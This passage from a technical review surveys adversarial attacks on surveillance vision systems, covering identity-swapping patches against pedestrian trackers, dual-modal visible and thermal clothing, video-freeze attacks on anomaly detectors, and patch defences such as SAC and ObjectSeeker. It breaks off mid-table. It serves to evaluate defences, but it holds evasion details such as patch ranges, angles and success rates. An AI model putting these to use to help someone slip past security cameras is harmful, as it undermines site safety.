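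Later attacks targeted the identities that trackers assign to people. *Tracklet-Switch Adversarial Attack against Pedestrian Multi-Object Tracking Trackers* (2021) altered video so that the tracker confused pedestrians whose paths crossed. In *PapMOT* (2025), Long, Jiang and colleagues designed a printable patch that makes the detector draw a false box over much of the wearer's own, so that the false box can take over the wearer's identity. They compared attacks by the number of identity switches as a percentage of the maximum they considered possible. The table gives their digital results for ByteTrack, a widely used tracker, on two standard collections of pedestrian video, MOT17 and the much more densely crowded MOT20.

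| Attack | Designed against | MOT17 | MOT20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Texture of Hu and colleagues | Detector | 6.0 | 3.2 |
| Patch of Thys and colleagues | Detector | 7.4 | 6.8 |
| Jia and colleagues, altered video | Detector and tracker | 25.4 | 27.0 |
| Tracklet-Switch, altered video | Detector and tracker | 42.3 | 64.2 |
| PapMOT patch | Detector and tracker | 79.5 | 53.9 |

Patches designed only to hide people rarely changed the identities that trackers assigned, which supports Jia and colleagues' main claim. PapMOT's lead on MOT17 may be partly due to its training on MOT17 footage. Tracklet-Switch did better than PapMOT on MOT20.

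The physical evidence for PapMOT is more limited. Long and colleagues filmed demonstrations in which a person carrying the patch changed identity, while plain white, plain black and photographic patches of the same size left identities unchanged, but they gave no success rate. The three patches they measured worked only between about 0.8 and 4.1 metres from the camera, and generally had to face it to within about 15 degrees. Because the attack also adds detection boxes, a simple intrusion alarm might raise more alerts. The attack is a greater threat to systems that follow a chosen person through a crowd.

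### Swapping identities by movement alone

Wang and colleagues' attack targets the tracker rather than the detector. A person moves near somebody else in a way that makes the tracker transfer his identity to the other person, so an operator following a suspect could end up following a bystander.

In a simulated surveillance scene where a computer planned the attacker's movements, the attack always worked against SORT, the simple tracker it was designed for, and worked 74% to 93% of the time against five other trackers. None of the six made the error in comparison runs without an attack. However, the simulation supplied perfect bounding boxes and dressed both people identically.

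Real people, who could not calculate their movements, did much worse. The table shows the results from a rooftop camera. The figures in brackets are for pairs of people whose paths crossed without any attack.

| Tracker | Uses appearance | Similar clothes | Different clothes |
|---|---|---|---|
| SORT | No | 30% (8%) | 32.5% (6%) |
| ByteTrack | No | 40% (12%) | 30% (8%) |
| OC-SORT | No | 27.5% (6%) | 32.5% (6%) |
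| Deep OC-SORT | Yes | 45% (14%) | 22.5% (10%) |
| BoT-SORT | Yes | 6.5% (4%) | 5% (2%) |
| StrongSORT | Yes | 0% (0%) | 0% (0%) |

Comparing appearance helped some trackers far more than others, so a buyer can't assume that a product with this feature is safe. StrongSORT was the most robust tracker tested but also the slowest. DeepSORT, an older tracker that relies mainly on appearance, transferred identities in 22.5% to 30% of crossings without an attack, even when the two people wore different clothes. A site that depends on following one person may therefore have more trouble with accidental swaps than with deliberate ones.

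### Trackers with a learned memory

Newer trackers combine detection and matching in one network, which passes a learned description of each person from frame to frame. Bouzidi, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested five of these trackers in *Out of Sight, Out of Track*. They measured performance with HOTA, a score from 0 to 100 that combines how well a tracker finds people with how well it keeps their identities.

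On MOT20, Jia and colleagues' attack lowered the score of one such tracker, MOTRv2, only from 59.6 to 58.3. MOTRv2 does not rely on the hand-written motion prediction that this attack exploits. A new attack, which fills the tracker's limited slots with false people, cut the score to 29.6. Bouzidi and colleagues conclude that attacks on older trackers are ineffective against the new kind, but in their own tests Daedalus, an older attack that floods a detector with false boxes, cut the same score to 29.3.

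Memory can also prolong an error. In one example, an attack on a single frame made the MeMOTR tracker lose everyone in the scene, and it did not start new paths until about 15 frames later. An older tracker that matches each frame separately would probably have recovered sooner. The attacker had full access to the model and altered the video directly. Calculating the attack took about three seconds per frame, far too slow for live video. Bouzidi and colleagues tested physical versions, which interfered with the camera's sensor, only in simulation. These lowered MOTRv2's score on MOT17 by about six points.

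Dela Cruz and colleagues reviewed this research in 2026 and found that there were still fewer attacks on tracking than on detectors. They proposed five stages of testing, from single digital frames to physical tests over time with both visible and thermal cameras, and noted that few studies cover all five.

### Combining several camera views

The simplest way to use several cameras is to run a detector on each and raise an alert if any of them finds a person. A man behind a post in one view may be in the open in another. A closer form of combination merges the views before deciding where people are. For flat ground, calibration of each camera gives nine numbers, h₁ to h₉, that link a point (X, Y) on the site plan to a point (u, v) in the picture:

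u = (h₁X + h₂Y + h₃) / (h₇X + h₈Y + h₉)

v = (h₄X + h₅Y + h₆) / (h₇X + h₈Y + h₉)

A network extracts features from every picture, uses these equations to place them on the site plan, and produces a map of where people are standing. The method depends on accurate calibration. If a storm turns one camera, the network puts features from that camera in the wrong place on the plan.

In *Fool the Hydra* (2023), Tarchoun, Alam and colleagues attacked two such systems, MVDet and MVDeTr, using Wildtrack, a set of videos from seven cameras around a courtyard. MVDet combines the views with a convolutional network. Its successor, MVDeTr, adds a transformer that processes all the views together. The researchers digitally pasted patches onto every person in all seven views and measured recall.

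| Patch | MVDet | MVDeTr |
|---|---|---|
| None | 93.2% | 93.3% |
| Thys and colleagues | 82.6% | 92.9% |
| A natural-looking patch from 2021 | 65.3% | 92.6% |
| Computed against all of MVDet's views | 27.1% | 93.3% |

The first two patches, both designed against single-camera detectors, had a limited effect on MVDet and almost none on MVDeTr. The test was harder on the detectors than a real attack would be, since a camera behind a real person would not see a patch on his chest. The extra views did not protect MVDet from a patch computed against the whole system. All seven views pass through the same network, so a pattern that exploits a weakness in that network can cause errors in every view.

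That patch had no effect on MVDeTr, so Tarchoun and colleagues computed another attack specifically against MVDeTr, which cut its recall to about half. Both successful attacks required detailed knowledge of the target system. The study tested no printed patches, so it does not show whether one could fool several real cameras at once. Extra views look like useful protection against existing patches, but they are weaker against an attacker who has a copy of the system.

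### Why visible and thermal images fail differently

A visible-light camera records reflected light, so darkness, glare, shadows and clothing that matches the background all cause trouble. A thermal camera records the heat radiation that surfaces give off. (Many "infrared" security cameras are not thermal. They light the scene with an infrared lamp and record the reflection.) The total power that a surface radiates rises with the fourth power of its absolute temperature. A jacket at 28°C therefore radiates about 28% more than ground at 10°C, if both are equally good emitters:

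(301 / 283)⁴ ≈ 1.28

On ground at 27°C, the difference is only about 1.3%. So a person can be easy to detect with a thermal camera on a cold, dark night but hard to detect on a warm afternoon, when an ordinary camera has plenty of light.

The same physics limits attacks. Wei, Huang and colleagues (2023) explain in *Unified Adversarial Patch for Cross-modal Attacks in the Physical World* that an infrared sensor does not record a pattern made only of colours, and a visible camera does not record a change in heat. An attack on one sensor can therefore leave the other working. Dela Cruz and colleagues suggest using disagreement between the two as a warning of an attack. This could work well in daylight, but at night a visible camera will often miss people whom the thermal one detects, and each miss would look like an attack.

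Wei and colleagues searched for one patch that would affect both visible and infrared images. They counted a success only if the detectors for both missed the person. The patch succeeded 73.3% of the time against a pair of YOLOv3 detectors and 69.2% against a pair of Faster R-CNN detectors. An alarm that needs only one of the two detectors to find a person would have failed at the same rates. Because the tests used two separate detectors, they are weaker evidence about a single network that merges the images first.

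In *Thermally Activated Dual-Modal Adversarial Clothing against AI Surveillance Systems*, Long, Jiang and colleagues (2025) found success rates of 38% to 54% on a visible dataset and 80% to 89% on an infrared one, depending on the detector. They scored each dataset separately, so these figures do not show how often both detectors would miss the same person. For YOLOv3, the rates were 54% and 85%. If both rates applied to the same group of people, the joint rate could be anywhere from 39% to 54%, depending on how much the misses overlapped. In physical tests, the clothing became less effective against visible detectors beyond 30 metres but still worked against infrared ones, so at that distance a site with both sensors could still have detected the wearer with its visible camera.

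### When a second sensor helps

Suppose a visible and a thermal detector each miss 10% of intruders. If the misses are independent, both miss the same intruder 0.1 × 0.1 = 1% of the time. If the misses have a correlation of ρ, the rate is

P(both miss) = m₁m₂ + ρ √(m₁(1 − m₁) m₂(1 − m₂))

where m₁ and m₂ are the two miss rates. The benefit also depends on whether the site raises an alert when either detector finds a person or only when both do.

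| Correlation between misses | Both miss | Detection rate, either sensor | Detection rate, both sensors required |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 99% | 81% |
| 0.5 | 5.5% | 94.5% | 85.5% |
| 1 | 10% | 90% | 90% |

With full correlation, the second sensor adds nothing to detection. Accepting an alert from either sensor also adds their false alarms together, apart from those that both raise at once. Requiring an alert from both removes false alarms that only one sensor raises, such as those caused by a moving shadow in the visible-light image, but does not reliably remove those caused by a fox, which is both visible and warm.

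Correlation can come from the site. The same post can block two sensors mounted on one pole, and heavy rain can degrade both images. Two detectors trained on the same footage of people walking may both miss a man who rolls. An attacker can also create correlation on purpose, as the joint patches do, so a low correlation measured over a season of ordinary weather does not carry over to a planned intrusion. An operator who checks alerts is a further safeguard, but only after some component has raised an alert.

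A team can measure how correlated two sensors' misses are by recording each sensor's result for every test intrusion, not just the combined alert. If each sensor misses 20 of 200 intrusions, they would both miss about two if their misses were independent. If they both miss eleven, the correlation is about 0.5, and the team should look at what those eleven intrusions had in common.

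## Anomaly detection on cameras it was not trained on, 2018 to 2026

Trackers and extra sensors help only with objects that a detector can recognise. DARPA's prototype was looking for people, so it raised no alert for a cardboard box crossing open ground. Video anomaly detection scores footage by how far it departs from a learned model of normal activity, so it might flag the box even if its training footage contained no boxes. But normal activity differs from camera to camera, and a model trained on one scene may be wrong about another. Most published scores come from footage of scenes that also appeared in training.

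### Three methods and their scores

One method trains a network on normal footage to reconstruct the current frame or predict the next one. The network should make larger errors when something unfamiliar happens. Two of the detectors tested by Mumcu, Doshi and Yilmaz (2022), in *Adversarial Machine Learning Attacks Against Video Anomaly Detection Systems*, measure the error with the peak signal-to-noise ratio:

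PSNR = 10 log₁₀(255² / MSE)

MSE is the average squared difference between predicted and actual pixel values, which range from 0 to 255. An MSE of 25 gives a PSNR of about 34, and an MSE of 100 gives about 28. A drop in PSNR signals an anomaly.

Another method uses a network that somebody has already trained on a large collection of images. The network turns each normal frame into a list of numbers, called features, and the system stores these lists. It then compares the features x of a new frame with the k most similar lists in the store, n₁ to n_k:

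score = 1 − (1/k) Σ cos(x, n_i)

The cosine is 1 when two lists point in the same direction, so a frame that closely resembles stored ones scores near 0.

Sultani, Chen and Shah took a different approach in 2018 with UCF-Crime, a collection of 1,900 surveillance videos covering 13 kinds of event, such as explosions and road accidents. The training labels only say whether a video is normal or abnormal, not when the event happens. The system divides each video into chunks and gives each chunk a score S_i between 0 and 1. In the version that Nafez, Vasei and colleagues (2025) use in *FrameShield*, the loss depends only on the highest score:

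L = −log(max S_i) for an abnormal video

L = −log(1 − max S_i) for a normal video

If four chunks score 0.1, 0.2, 0.9 and 0.3, the loss is 0.11 for an abnormal video and 2.30 for a normal one. In both cases, training directly adjusts only the score of 0.9. Labelling whole videos instead of chunks saves a lot of work, but the loss does not require the highest-scoring chunk to contain the event. If most of the abnormal videos show petrol stations, the network can lower its loss by giving every petrol station a high score. Chen, Nan and colleagues (2026), in *Structured Evidence Selection for Weakly Supervised Video Anomaly Detection*, argue that existing models rely on the scene in this way, as action classifiers do.

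### Why rare is not the same as dangerous

A model trained only on normal footage measures how unusual something is. Rashidi (2026), in *Benchmark AUC Is Not Deployable Reliability*, points out that the labels in common test sets also mark unusual events rather than threats. The anomalies include bicycles and carts in the UCSD footage of pedestrian walkways, and running and throwing in Avenue, a campus dataset.

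Real sites have many rare but harmless events, such as fire drills or the first snow of the year. In *STEP* (2026), a model trained on animated scenes produced more false positives on real campus footage because the footage contained harmless movements that the model had not seen. Dangerous behaviour can also look ordinary, as when a thief walks in with a stolen pass. If people take a short cut across a railway line every day while the system is learning, it will treat the crossing as normal.

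Training on labelled crimes reduces this problem because the labels identify the events that matter, but the model may then miss events that have no label. *Pistachio* (2025) is a synthetic benchmark with 31 types of anomaly, more than half of them absent from earlier benchmarks. It reports a marked drop in performance on the new types.

### The June 2026 audit

Rashidi tested how well the stored-features method works on a new camera. The audit used two UCSD walkway datasets (Ped1 and Ped2), Avenue, and ShanghaiTech, which covers 13 campus scenes. Rashidi stored features of normal frames from each dataset in turn, then scored test frames from that dataset and the other three. Repeating this with four feature extractors (CLIP, DINOv2, ResNet-50 and EfficientNet-B0) gave 64 tests, 48 of them across datasets.

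The mean AUC was 0.704 on the same dataset and 0.499 on the others, which is no better than guessing. The table shows the results for DINOv2.

| Test footage | Ped1 features stored | Ped2 features stored | Avenue features stored | ShanghaiTech features stored |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ped1 | 0.688 | 0.484 | 0.462 | 0.540 |
| Ped2 | 0.564 | 0.901 | 0.570 | 0.714 |
| Avenue | 0.436 | 0.391 | 0.625 | 0.486 |
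| ShanghaiTech | 0.380 | 0.350 | 0.498 | 0.686 |

The scores average 0.499 but vary widely. Ped2 features tested on ShanghaiTech scored 0.350, which is worse than guessing, because normal ShanghaiTech frames tended to look less like the Ped2 walkway than anomalous ones did, so the detector tended to rank normal frames as more anomalous. Yet features stored from ShanghaiTech scored 0.714 on Ped2, better than on ShanghaiTech's own test footage. A detector could therefore be moderately useful on one new camera and misleading on the next, and a buyer would need labelled events from each camera to tell the difference.

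Rashidi also concludes that stronger features transfer worse, but the evidence is weak. DINOv2 had the highest average when trained and tested on the same dataset (0.725) and the lowest when tested on others (0.490). The reverse was true of ResNet-50 (0.686 and 0.511). The difference between 0.490 and 0.511 is tiny compared with the differences between pairs of datasets.

### What the audit leaves open

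Each list of features described a whole frame, shrunk to 224 pixels. A distant cyclist might fill 1% of that frame while the background fills most of the rest, so a change of camera can alter the features far more than a cyclist does. Methods that examine people or small regions separately might transfer better to new cameras.

The detector was also weak on familiar footage. It scored between 0.60 and 0.63 on Avenue, whereas the three trained detectors in Mumcu and colleagues' tests scored between 0.85 and 0.89. Rashidi repeated part of the audit with a different distance measure and got almost the same results, but used the same frozen features, which came from extractors with no further training for this task. The audit is good evidence that these features transfer badly, but it can't show that every anomaly detector does.

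This method requires no further training, so an installer could also avoid the problem by recording normal footage from the new camera and storing its features. That should bring performance closer to the same-dataset average of 0.704, which is still poor. With the threshold set to catch 90% of anomalous frames, the detector wrongly flagged 73% of normal frames on familiar datasets, or about 26,400 an hour.

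On unfamiliar datasets, the figure was about 32,500 an hour. Rashidi calls these false alarms, but each is a single frame, counted at 10 frames per second. An hour contains 36,000 frames, and a random score that catches 90% of anomalous frames also flags 90% of normal ones, or 32,400. The figure therefore adds nothing to the finding that the detector was guessing. It also overstates the number of separate alerts, because one minute of continuously high scores counts as 600. The Home Office's limit of one false alarm every five seconds would cap the total at 720 an hour, which is still more than any control room could handle.

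### Trained detectors and adaptation to a new camera

Trained detectors may have the same problem. Chen and colleagues report an AUC of 0.980 on ShanghaiTech and 0.885 on UCF-Crime, but each time they trained and tested their model on videos from the same dataset. They also warn that models that rely on the scene generalise less well to other scenes. ShanghaiTech's usual split for this kind of training puts all 13 backgrounds in both the training and test sets, which probably helps explain its higher score.

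One remedy is to remove the background. *VQ-VAD* (2026) reduces people to moving skeletons and learns normal movement from a separate dataset. Without adaptation, it scored 0.751 on ShanghaiTech, about the same as some older skeleton methods trained on that dataset. On the harder HuVAD dataset, it scored 0.574, while an older method trained on HuVAD scored 0.761. Skeletons also leave out objects such as bags, bicycles and cardboard boxes.

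Another remedy is to adjust the system with footage from the new camera. *Few-shot Scene-adaptive Anomaly Detection* (2020) trained a model on many scenes so that it could adapt to a new one using a few frames. *A Modular and Unified Framework for Detecting and Localizing Video Anomalies* (2021) kept its general-purpose components and reset the alarm threshold using sequences of 10 frames. Both methods are quick to apply at installation, but a few frames recorded on a dry afternoon will not show rain or headlights.

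### Vision-language models on other datasets

A vision-language model can classify a scene, such as a fight, without training on footage from the site, because it was trained on a huge range of images and text. It has other, more general weaknesses.

In *COPRA*, Jacob, Liu and colleagues (2026) adapt such a model to each video. A small network takes eight frames and generates about a million extra weights for a model that already has 8 billion. They trained this network on UCF-Crime and tested it on XD-Violence, a collection of violent and ordinary videos. The adapted model's AUC was 0.9098, compared with 0.9063 without the extra weights. Later steps that combined and smoothed the results had raised both scores, from 0.759 for the adapted model and 0.718 for the original.

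*Linguistic Relative Policy Optimization for Video Anomaly Reasoning* (Leng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) gives a model written rules and leaves its weights unchanged. The model produces several explanations for each training video, and a second model compares the better ones with the worse ones and edits the list of rules. With rules learned from XD-Violence, the model scored an AUC of 0.762 on UBnormal, a dataset of animated scenes, compared with 0.717 for an earlier method that learns a set of questions.

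Other systems use no anomaly training. In *RoMod* (2026), models simply asked whether a clip was anomalous scored up to 0.750 on UCF-Crime but only 0.57 to 0.59 on UBnormal. Training with a small amount of labelled data raised the UBnormal score to 0.792. *Context-structured Video Anomaly Detection with Large Vision-Language Models* (Kim, Oh and colleagues, 2026) analyses the setting, the objects and the order of events separately, then combines the answers. Scored on whole videos rather than frames, this method reached an AUC of 0.929 on UCF-Crime and 0.716 on UBnormal.

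Kim and colleagues' yes-or-no results are less encouraging. With 32 frames per video, the system detected 30% of the abnormal UBnormal videos at its most sensitive setting. It raised no false alerts on UBnormal, but only 53 of the 211 videos were normal. In one UCF-Crime video, the system missed the event because it happened between the sampled frames. An intruder who crosses a fence in four seconds could escape detection in the same way.

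### Were the test scenes really new?

The XD-Violence videos were new to the part of COPRA that Jacob and colleagues trained. But XD-Violence shares some kinds of event with the training data, such as explosions, so this mainly tested COPRA on new footage rather than new kinds of danger. XD-Violence also includes films and online videos, which are very different from fixed security camera footage.

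The underlying vision-language model may have been trained on the test videos. All the test sets used with these models are older than the models, and much of the footage came from the internet. The unadapted model's score of 0.906 could reflect a general ability to recognise violence, earlier training on the videos, or both.

UBnormal's 29 animated scenes are clearly unlike those in XD-Violence or UCF-Crime, and models score much lower on them. However, this may partly be because the models have trouble with computer graphics, which would not matter on a real camera. Unpublished footage from ordinary cameras would provide more convincing evidence.

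### One camera is harder than many videos

These benchmarks also reward an ability that a fixed camera barely uses. UCF-Crime and XD-Violence combine hundreds of videos from different places. Suppose a model gives every frame of an abnormal video a score of 1 and every frame of a normal video a score of 0. If 90% of the normal frames are in normal videos and the rest are in abnormal ones, its AUC is

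0.9 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.95

The second term counts each tie as half. This model has an excellent AUC, but its scores don't show when anything happened. It would be useless on a single camera, where the background hardly changes.

Nguetche, Belal and colleagues (2026), in *VIDE*, tested PRISM, an earlier method that compares video clips with written descriptions of normal and abnormal events. They measured separately how well it recognised which videos contained an event and how well it located the event within a video. When they gave every clip its video's average score, the AUC was 0.83 to 0.92, depending on the dataset and the network that processed the clips. When they subtracted that average, leaving only differences within each video, the AUC was 0.58 to 0.72. Much of PRISM's success therefore came from recognising which videos contained an event.

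VIDE tries to improve on this by learning what is normal from the test video itself. It first scores every clip with PRISM, then estimates the features of normal activity as a weighted average of the clips, in which a clip with score s_t gets the weight

w_t ∝ exp(−(s_t − s_min) / γ)

Clips with low scores count most, and γ sets how quickly the weight falls as the score rises. VIDE then moves PRISM's general description of normal activity partway towards this estimate. Moving it all the way made the results worse on average.

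On MSAD, a set of videos of many kinds of scene, VIDE scored 0.953 overall and 0.811 on the videos containing an anomaly. PRISM's best overall score was 0.921, with 0.703 on the videos containing an anomaly. This is a real improvement in the harder task, and VIDE used no labels from the test videos. But VIDE uses the whole recording, including clips from after the event, while a live alarm has only the footage up to that moment. VIDE's average precision on UCF-Crime was only 43%, despite an AUC of 0.903, because most of the frames are normal.

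### Frozen pictures and false alarms

Anomaly detectors can also mistake any disturbance in the video for an anomaly. Mumcu and colleagues disrupted a wireless camera's connection and found that its video slowed down, froze, skipped forward or lost resolution. They then simulated these effects on standard test videos. The table shows AUC when the video slowed, froze and then caught up over 500 frames, or about 17 seconds.

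| Detector and dataset | Normal video | Disrupted video |
|---|---|---|
| Future-frame prediction, Avenue | 0.850 | 0.684 |
| Future-frame prediction, ShanghaiTech | 0.728 | 0.550 |
| Memory-guided detector, Avenue | 0.885 | 0.740 |
| Modular detector, Avenue | 0.887 | 0.770 |

Slow or fast playback made frames harder to predict, which lowered PSNR and could cause false alarms. Freezing the video raised PSNR, because an unchanging picture is easy to predict. When Mumcu and colleagues extended the freeze to cover an anomaly in one test video, the drop in PSNR that had revealed it disappeared.

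An attacker would have to time the freeze to match the intrusion, and one edited video is little evidence of how often that would work. A basic check that new frames are still arriving should catch a long freeze. False alarms may be the more common problem, since Mumcu and colleagues note that the attack is almost indistinguishable from an ordinary bad connection. Even repeating one frame in every ten, which a viewer would not notice, reduced the AUC of the memory-guided detector from 0.885 to 0.831.

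### FrameShield

Nafez and colleagues studied an attacker who can alter the pixels directly and has full access to the model. Their attack uses projected gradient descent to raise the anomaly score of every normal frame and lower that of every abnormal one. Each step adds Y · a · sign(g) to the video, where a is the step size, g is the gradient of the anomaly scores, and Y is +1 for normal frames and −1 for abnormal ones.

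The usual defence is adversarial training, in which the model learns from attacked examples. This is difficult when only whole videos have labels. The loss depends on the highest-scoring chunk, so an attack built from its gradient barely changes the other chunks. Training on such examples does little to prepare the model for an attack on every frame.

FrameShield therefore creates its own labels for each chunk of 16 frames. It first trains a model on the video labels, then uses that model to score the chunks of each abnormal training video, labelling those above 0.5 as abnormal. It labels every chunk of a normal video as normal. Because some of the labels for abnormal videos will be wrong, FrameShield also makes artificial anomalies with exact labels. It finds a prominent object in a normal video, heavily distorts the area around it, and moves the distorted patch along a curved path from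 frame to frame. Finally, it trains on all these chunks while applying adversarial attacks to them.

On the abnormal UCF-Crime videos, adding artificial anomalies to the model's own labels raised the AUC under attack from 0.154 to 0.534. Artificial anomalies alone gave an AUC of 0.394.

The next table compares FrameShield with VadCLIP, a detector without this protection. TAD is a dataset of traffic videos.

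| Test videos | VadCLIP, clean | VadCLIP, attacked | FrameShield, clean | FrameShield, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ShanghaiTech, all | 0.975 | 0.036 | 0.895 | 0.871 |
| UCF-Crime, all | 0.880 | 0.082 | 0.802 | 0.787 |
| UCF-Crime, abnormal only | 0.693 | 0.080 | 0.601 | 0.534 |
| TAD, all | 0.927 | 0.051 | 0.851 | 0.772 |
| TAD, abnormal only | 0.619 | 0.083 | 0.509 | 0.300 |

The attack almost completely reversed VadCLIP's rankings, while FrameShield kept most of its overall performance. In exchange, FrameShield lost about eight points of AUC on clean video. It was much weaker within abnormal videos, and on TAD it was close to chance there even without an attack, so its high overall score came mainly from telling videos apart. Stronger attacks reduced its overall UCF-Crime score further, from 0.787 to about 0.72.

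These results assume a perturbation of at most 0.5 on the brightness scale of 0 to 255, while many of the earlier attacks on video files allowed changes of 8 or 10. Ordinary 8-bit video stores only whole brightness levels, so it cannot hold a change of half a level, and the attacker would need access to the numbers that enter the model after decoding.

Nafez and colleagues also tried training against larger perturbations, using ShanghaiTech with correct labels for every frame. The clean AUC was 0.954 with a perturbation limit of 0.5, but fell to 0.681 with a limit of 1 and 0.634 with a limit of 2. FrameShield therefore could not simply be trained against the larger perturbations that an attacker with this much access could use.

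## Defences and organised red-team programmes, 2019 to 2026

FrameShield resists very slight changes across the whole picture. A printed patch makes much larger changes but only to part of the picture, and defences against patches exploit this. Some train the detector on images that contain patches, others find the patch and cover it, and a few come with a proof that no patch of a given size can hide certain objects. Researchers have tested these defences mostly on still photographs, and several that scored well later failed against attacks designed to defeat them.

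### Training on attacked images

Adversarial training for a detector repeats a short cycle. The program takes a labelled photograph, computes the patch that most increases the detector's loss, and pastes it in. It then adjusts the detector's weights so that the detector gives the correct answer anyway. In mathematical terms, it looks for the weights θ that

minimise over θ: E [ max over p of L(h_θ(A(x, l, p)), y) ]

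Here A pastes patch p onto image x at location l, h_θ is the detector, and y is the correct set of boxes.

Finding the inner maximum takes a lot of computation, because every training image needs its own attack. In *Segment and Complete* (2021), Liu, Levine and colleagues trained Faster R-CNN this way on COCO, a large collection of everyday photographs. Each of the ten passes through the images took about 32 hours on ten graphics processors, or nearly two weeks in total. A patch can also appear anywhere in the picture, on or near any object, and *IPG* (2025) notes that there are too many combinations to compute a new patch at every training step.

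The benefit was small. On a scale of 0 to 100, average precision rose only from 14.4 to 18.6 on images with a patch 100 pixels square, and fell from 49.0 to 40.2 on clean images. A site would lose almost nine points in normal operation to gain about four during an attack. Longer training might have improved the results, but Liu and colleagues stopped at ten passes because of the computing cost.

### Finding the patch and covering it

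Masking cleans up the image before it reaches the detector and doesn't change the detector itself. Local gradients smoothing (LGS), a simple version from 2019, smooths regions where neighbouring pixels differ sharply, as they do in many computed attack patterns.

Liu and colleagues' own defence, SAC, uses a second network, called a segmenter, to find the patch. The segmenter gives every pixel a probability of belonging to a patch, and SAC marks the pixels above 0.5. An attacker may have designed the patch to leave gaps in this mask, so SAC then fills in the likely shape. It covers every s-by-s square S for which

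d(M, S) / s² ≤ γ

where M is the segmenter's mask and d counts the pixels on which M and S disagree. Finally, SAC blacks out the covered area and runs the detector on the rest.

Filling in the shape provides a limited guarantee. If the real patch is 100 by 100 pixels and γ is 0.3, for example, SAC is guaranteed to cover the whole patch only if the segmenter misjudges no more than 3,000 pixels. Liu and colleagues therefore trained the segmenter on 55,000 attacked images, then on patches computed to fool the segmenter itself.

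### Attacks designed against the defence

The results depend heavily on whether the attacker takes the defence into account. The table shows average precision on COCO with a 100-pixel patch.

| Defence | No patch | Patch computed against the detector alone | Patch computed against detector and defence |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 49.0 | 14.4 | 14.4 |
| JPEG compression | 45.6 | 37.2 | 18.0 |
| LGS | 42.7 | 35.2 | 15.9 |
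| Adversarial training | 40.2 | 18.6 | 18.6 |
| SAC | 49.0 | 45.0 | 44.0 |

LGS raised the score by 20.8 points against the ordinary patch, but by only 1.5 points against the adaptive one. Liu and colleagues made the adaptive patch by running each trial image through the smoothing step, but calculating the gradients as if smoothing had left the image unchanged. This crude approximation was enough to find patches that still worked after smoothing. LGS also lowered everyday performance by six points. A buyer who saw only the results for ordinary patches would not have known that it gave almost no protection against an attacker who knew about the defence.

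SAC lost only one point and seemed to be the exception. But four years later, *Revisiting Adversarial Patch Defenses on Object Detectors* (Zheng, Sun and colleagues, 2025) found that an adaptive attack easily bypassed it. Liu and colleagues had used the strongest attack they could find, so carelessness does not explain the difference. The people who build a defence are poorly placed to tell whether an attack failed because the defence was strong or because the attack was weak.

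SAC also did poorly against the "invisibility cloak", an older pattern that was not designed to defeat it. When Zheng and colleagues applied the pattern to images of pedestrians, average precision with SAC was only 4.2. After they retrained SAC on a much more varied set of patches, the score rose to 71.3, even though the new set did not include the cloak. The same retraining helped Ad-YOLO, a detector that treats patches as an extra class of object, much less, raising its score from 18.3 to 22.4.

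### The strongest masking defences of 2025

Zheng and colleagues compared 11 defences on 11 detectors, using 94,000 images of pedestrians and 94 patches from 13 kinds of attack. The table shows the average precision for five of the defences, both as a mean over all detectors and as the worst single result. The last column describes how well each defence resisted attacks designed against it.

| Defence | Mean | Worst case | Adaptive attacks |
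|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30.7 | – | – |
| SAC | 60.9 | 20.6 | Easily bypassed |
| DIFFender | 56.2 | 12.0 | More resistant than NutNet |
| NAPGuard | 75.9 | 46.9 | Less resistant than PAD |
| PAD | 76.1 | 41.0 | Largely unaffected |
| NutNet | 76.5 | 55.8 | Less resistant than DIFFender |

NutNet, which looks for regions that differ from clean images, did best against fixed patches and, at about 70 milliseconds per image, is fast enough for many live systems. DIFFender did much worse against fixed patches but resisted adaptive attacks better, because it adds random noise that makes the attacker's calculations harder. A ranking on fixed patches is therefore a poor guide to which defence will best resist an attacker who knows how it works.

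PAD scored high and had the strongest resistance, but it takes about 30 seconds per image, far too slow for a live alarm. It also did worse than many other defences on Zheng and colleagues' photographs of 30 printed patches, taken at distances of 3 to 9 metres, because it tended to mistake people for patches and remove them. This error is especially serious in a security system because it can hide an intruder.

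There is also reason to be cautious about PAD's resistance, which Zheng and colleagues attribute to a large, complex segmentation model that makes gradients hard to optimise. This hinders attackers but does not prove that the defence will hold, and attackers have overcome similar obstacles before.

The benchmark also shows that testers can misjudge a defence if they measure only how accurately it locates patches. NAPGuard located patches most accurately, but NutNet, which was only average at this, let fewer attacks succeed. A mask that overlaps the patch almost perfectly may still leave enough of it visible to affect the detector. *The Unseen Adversaries* (2026) still described existing defences as vulnerable to patches and noise unlike those they were built for.

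### Proving that a patch cannot hide an object

A certified defence comes with a proof that covers every pattern an attacker could print. PatchGuard, an early example for image classifiers, uses a network in which each internal feature depends on only a small part of the image, so a small patch can corrupt only a few features. *ObjectSeeker* (Xiang, Valtchanov and colleagues, 2022) describes a defence for object detectors that uses masking instead.

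ObjectSeeker draws 30 vertical and 30 horizontal lines across the image. For each line, it blacks out one side and then the other, which makes 120 masked images in addition to the original. It runs an ordinary detector on what remains visible in each.

Suppose a man holds a patch against his chest. One mask blacks out everything above a horizontal line at his waist, including the whole patch, so the masked image is the same whatever the attacker printed. If the detector finds the man's legs in that image, it will find them for every possible pattern. The software does not need to locate the patch, because it tries all 120 masks.

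The detector normally finds the same person in many of the masked images, so the software has to remove duplicate boxes. The attacker's one remaining option is a patch that creates a false box in the original image, which might make the software discard the correct box as a duplicate. But ObjectSeeker discards a box from a masked image only if a box from the original image covers more than 60% of it.

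So b must share more than τ|m| pixels with m, where |m| is the area of m. Some of those pixels may lie outside the man's true box g, but no more than |m \ g|, the area of m outside g. Box b must therefore cover more than this share of the man's true box:

(τ|m| − |m \ g|) / |g|

If his true box contains 4,000 pixels and the box around his legs contains 2,200, with 200 of them outside the true box, the share is (0.6 × 2,200 − 200) / 4,000 = 28%. The attacker can remove the good box only by supplying another "person" box that covers more than 28% of the man. The software then merges the overlapping boxes that survive. Merging cannot reduce how much of him they cover, so the output contains a box on him whatever the patch looks like.

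To certify an object in a test image, the researchers repeat this check for every position a patch of the stated size could occupy. The object passes if, for every position, at least one mask removes the whole patch and leaves a box whose guaranteed share is above zero.

### What the certificate covers and costs

Xiang and colleagues tested two detectors on COCO and on VOC, a smaller collection of photographs. The patch was a square covering 1% of the image. They set the confidence thresholds so that, without an attack, the detectors found 80% of the objects in VOC and 60% in COCO.

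| Detector and photographs | Average precision, undefended | Average precision, ObjectSeeker | Certified, patch far from object | Certified, patch near object | Certified, patch on object |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
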